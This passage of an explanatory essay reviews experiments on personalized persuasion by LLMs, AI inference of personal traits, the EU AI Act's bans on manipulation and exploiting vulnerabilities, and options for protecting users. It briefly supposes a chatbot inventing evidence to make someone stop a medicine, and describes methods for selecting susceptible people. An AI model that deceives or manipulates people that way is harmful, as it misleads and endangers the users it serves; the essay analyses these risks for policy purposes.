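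The personalized messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people. This might point to a vulnerability, but age was the only one of six traits that showed a difference, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teaching in schools. Personalized messages did not clearly outperform general ones, and neither did six-turn conversations. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, which is precise for this field. But the effects were only 2.5 to 4 points, so personalization could have increased them by a third without being detected.

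Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in British experiments large enough to detect even a tiny benefit. They tried giving the LLM a participant's initial rating and written reasons, training it on conversations that included personal data, and using such data to select the most persuasive replies. The personal data covered nine characteristics, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

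### Why the experiments disagree

All four results are compatible with a benefit of less than a point. Salvi's interval nearly reaches zero, the interval around Hackenburg and Margetts's average extends to a small benefit, and Argyle's experiments could not have detected a benefit that small. Chance may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

The debate format may explain some of the rest. Salvi and colleagues made participants defend an assigned side, and participants tended to become more convinced of that side unless their opponent was personalized GPT-4. Part of the personal data's effect may have been to counteract this tendency. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences per stage, so picking the right point could have mattered more than in a conversation with room for dozens of claims. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and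 without personal data, and they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised.

Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that testing one model with one prompt can't show that personalization never works. The LLM in their experiment had to guess what would appeal to, say, an older Republican, whereas a campaign can learn this from the results of its messages.

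Ben Tappin and colleagues took that approach before AI dialogue became widespread, in an experiment described in MIT News' *Study*. They showed more than 23,000 Americans video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested its choices on more than 5,000 other people. Matching advertisements to one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but using more attributes added no further benefit.

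The size of the benefit depended heavily on the issue. Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro-targeting* reports that matched messages on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, while MIT News reports smaller benefits in a second experiment. Percentages can also make a modest gain look large. If the best single advertisement moves opinion by 3 points, a 70% gain adds about 2 points.

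LLMs may also personalize badly because they change the wrong part of a message. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 advertise a smartwatch to people who are open to new experiences. GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" and neglected what it does. In the first study, people preferred the message written for their own personality in only one of four combinations of product and trait. When the researchers told GPT-4 which features to mention in every version, people preferred the matched message much more reliably, including in 16 of 18 comparisons in the third study.

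This outcome differs from those in the political experiments. Participants read two messages side by side and chose the more persuasive one, so the study did not measure how far either message changed their opinions. Outcomes also varied in the data Hölbling and colleagues compiled for their meta-analysis, from perceived effectiveness to compliance, which makes studies of persuasion by LLMs harder to compare.

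Even a real matching effect may be useless to an advertiser. In one study, people on average preferred the extraverted wording for a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 SD. The largest gap in preference between people high and low in any trait was 0.68 SD, which would put introverts only about 0.34 SD below the average. Introverts must therefore have preferred that wording too, so the best strategy was to show it to everyone.

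Other results are also mixed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that matching political advertisements to people's personalities made the advertisements slightly more persuasive. In their simulation, this persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than general ones in one of two studies, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

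A campaign against a policy could target voters by showing each one the message about it that they would like least. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, trained a model to predict which climate policies and arguments individual Britons would like. Messages that people were likely to dislike reduced support more than messages they were likely to like increased it. A single message with broad appeal raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%, and individually chosen messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action.

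### What an AI can learn in conversation

An AI can learn about someone without a database. Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from messages, posts and the pictures people liked. But the inferences about personality are rough. In 2024, Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at about 0.29.

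If an AI could infer open-minded thinking equally well, the gain from choosing the most open-minded fifth would shrink from 5.2 points to about 1.5 (0.29 × 5.2). This assumes that the AI's estimate predicts susceptibility only through that trait, but an AI might also pick up other signs of susceptibility, such as how firmly a person states an opinion.

Such signs appear only once the AI is talking to someone, which is too late to help choose whom to contact. But a chatbot could raise a subject with everyone and continue only with those who seem receptive. If that raised the correlation in the illustration from 0.3 to 0.5, the gain from choosing the top fifth would rise from 1.7 points to 2.8. The chatbot would have to distinguish people who are changing their minds from people who are just being polite, a problem that self-reported change also has.

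Conversation should help more with personalization, because people state their objections and the AI can answer them. This may be why personal data adds so little in experiments with dialogue. Even without the data, the AI can learn what a person thinks from their first reply, so the 0.43 points in the British experiments measure only the value of knowing it in advance, not the full value of adapting to a person.

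Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change at each turn. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models and about 0.6 to that of commercial ones. Personal data added little to the predictor's choices, so the predictor seems to have learned mostly which replies work on people in general.

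A company with millions of users could collect far more data than these researchers had. David Rand told MIT News that Facebook can see whether people buy an advertised product and use that to improve its targeting, whereas political campaigns rarely find out whether they changed anyone's mind. A chatbot could ask users whether they had changed their minds, or look for signs of it in what they say weeks later. By varying the chatbot's arguments at random, the company could estimate who is easiest to persuade and which arguments work best on which people. No published study shows how much better than 0.3 such predictions could become.

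### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans two practices relevant to targeting susceptible people. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) includes the harm condition in its summary of the manipulation ban.

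The bans on manipulation and exploitation took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Evans and Nance, *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*). Both bans remain in force after amendments in 2026 added further prohibitions to the same article. One of these, a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

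The European Commission published guidelines on the original bans two days after the bans took effect. The law firm Freshfields points out that the guidelines are not binding and that regulators must assess each case individually. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that a practice is illegal only if it meets every condition of a ban. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a practice can be illegal even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone.

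The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. An AI that openly argues for a tax using accurate facts would presumably qualify, even if it changed many minds. A chatbot that invented evidence to make someone stop taking a medicine would be much closer to prohibited persuasion, because it would deceive people and could seriously harm them. Hidden political persuasion is harder to classify, because changing someone's opinion on basic income doesn't obviously do them significant harm.

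The traits that best predict persuasion in experiments are not on the list of vulnerabilities. Trust in AI affected how well debunking dialogues worked, while age and education had no clear effect. Neither trust nor loneliness is listed, and exploiting either would more naturally fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. The mismatch makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, because a child or someone in desperate financial trouble may suffer more from bad advice without being easier to persuade in general. But a company that selected people only by their predicted response to an AI could find it easier to argue that it wasn't exploiting any of the listed vulnerabilities.

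Enforcement is still at an early stage. In July 2026 the European Commission announced a new team to monitor AI companies, adding 38 people to its AI Office, as McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks its rules address. To prove that a company was targeting susceptible people, investigators would probably need its internal data, because users can't easily see that a chatbot treats them differently from other users.

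### Protecting everyone or those most at risk

A government or AI company that wants to limit harmful persuasion can protect all users, for example by requiring an LLM to make only accurate claims, or focus on those it considers most vulnerable. Current predictions of susceptibility are weak, which is a reason to prefer general measures. In the illustration with a correlation of 0.3, protecting only the fifth of people predicted to be most susceptible would miss about two-thirds of the fifth who actually are.

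Targeting the most susceptible fifth of people would miss most of the opinion change even if predictions were perfect, because many other people each move a moderate amount. If the average effect is 9.4 points and individual effects have an SD of 4, the most susceptible fifth account for about 32% of all opinion change. If predicted and actual effects have a correlation of 0.3, the fifth selected account for 24%, slightly more than their 20% share of the population.

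Selective protection also requires finding out who is susceptible. A company would have to record people's trust in AI, loneliness or state of mind, and the list would be just as useful for manipulating them as for protecting them. People on the list might resent extra warnings or restrictions, and most of the people predicted to be highly susceptible wouldn't be among the most susceptible.

But general measures have drawbacks too. Warnings may make people doubt accurate information as well as false claims, and their effect on personalized messages is limited. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities kept their advantage over unmatched ones despite pop-up warnings. This is consistent with the experiments in which a short notice cut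 AI persuasion by up to half, because a warning could weaken matched and unmatched messages equally and leave the gap between them.

The case for protecting some people more than others is stronger when they would lose much more to a scam, even if they are no easier to deceive. Suppose scammers approach 200 older people, who would each lose $10,000 if deceived, and 800 younger people, who would each lose $1,000. If 5% of each group is deceived, the expected losses are $100,000 for the older group and $40,000 for the younger group. Protecting only the older group could prevent up to 71% of the total losses. A bank could do this by delaying unusually large transfers, without predicting who is easier to deceive.

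The same reasoning applies to people in crisis. When someone explicitly expresses suicidal intent and a chatbot encourages them to contact a crisis line, it is responding to what they said and doesn't have to infer a hidden vulnerability from their personality. Human help is also too scarce to offer after every conversation, so some selection is unavoidable.

For political persuasion, there is no comparable sign that some people stand to lose much more than others. General rules on accuracy and hidden instructions therefore make more sense than lists of persuadable voters. People who want more protection could, for instance, turn on a setting that makes a chatbot present opposing arguments. That would avoid secret profiling, but the people who turned it on would probably already be wary of AI.
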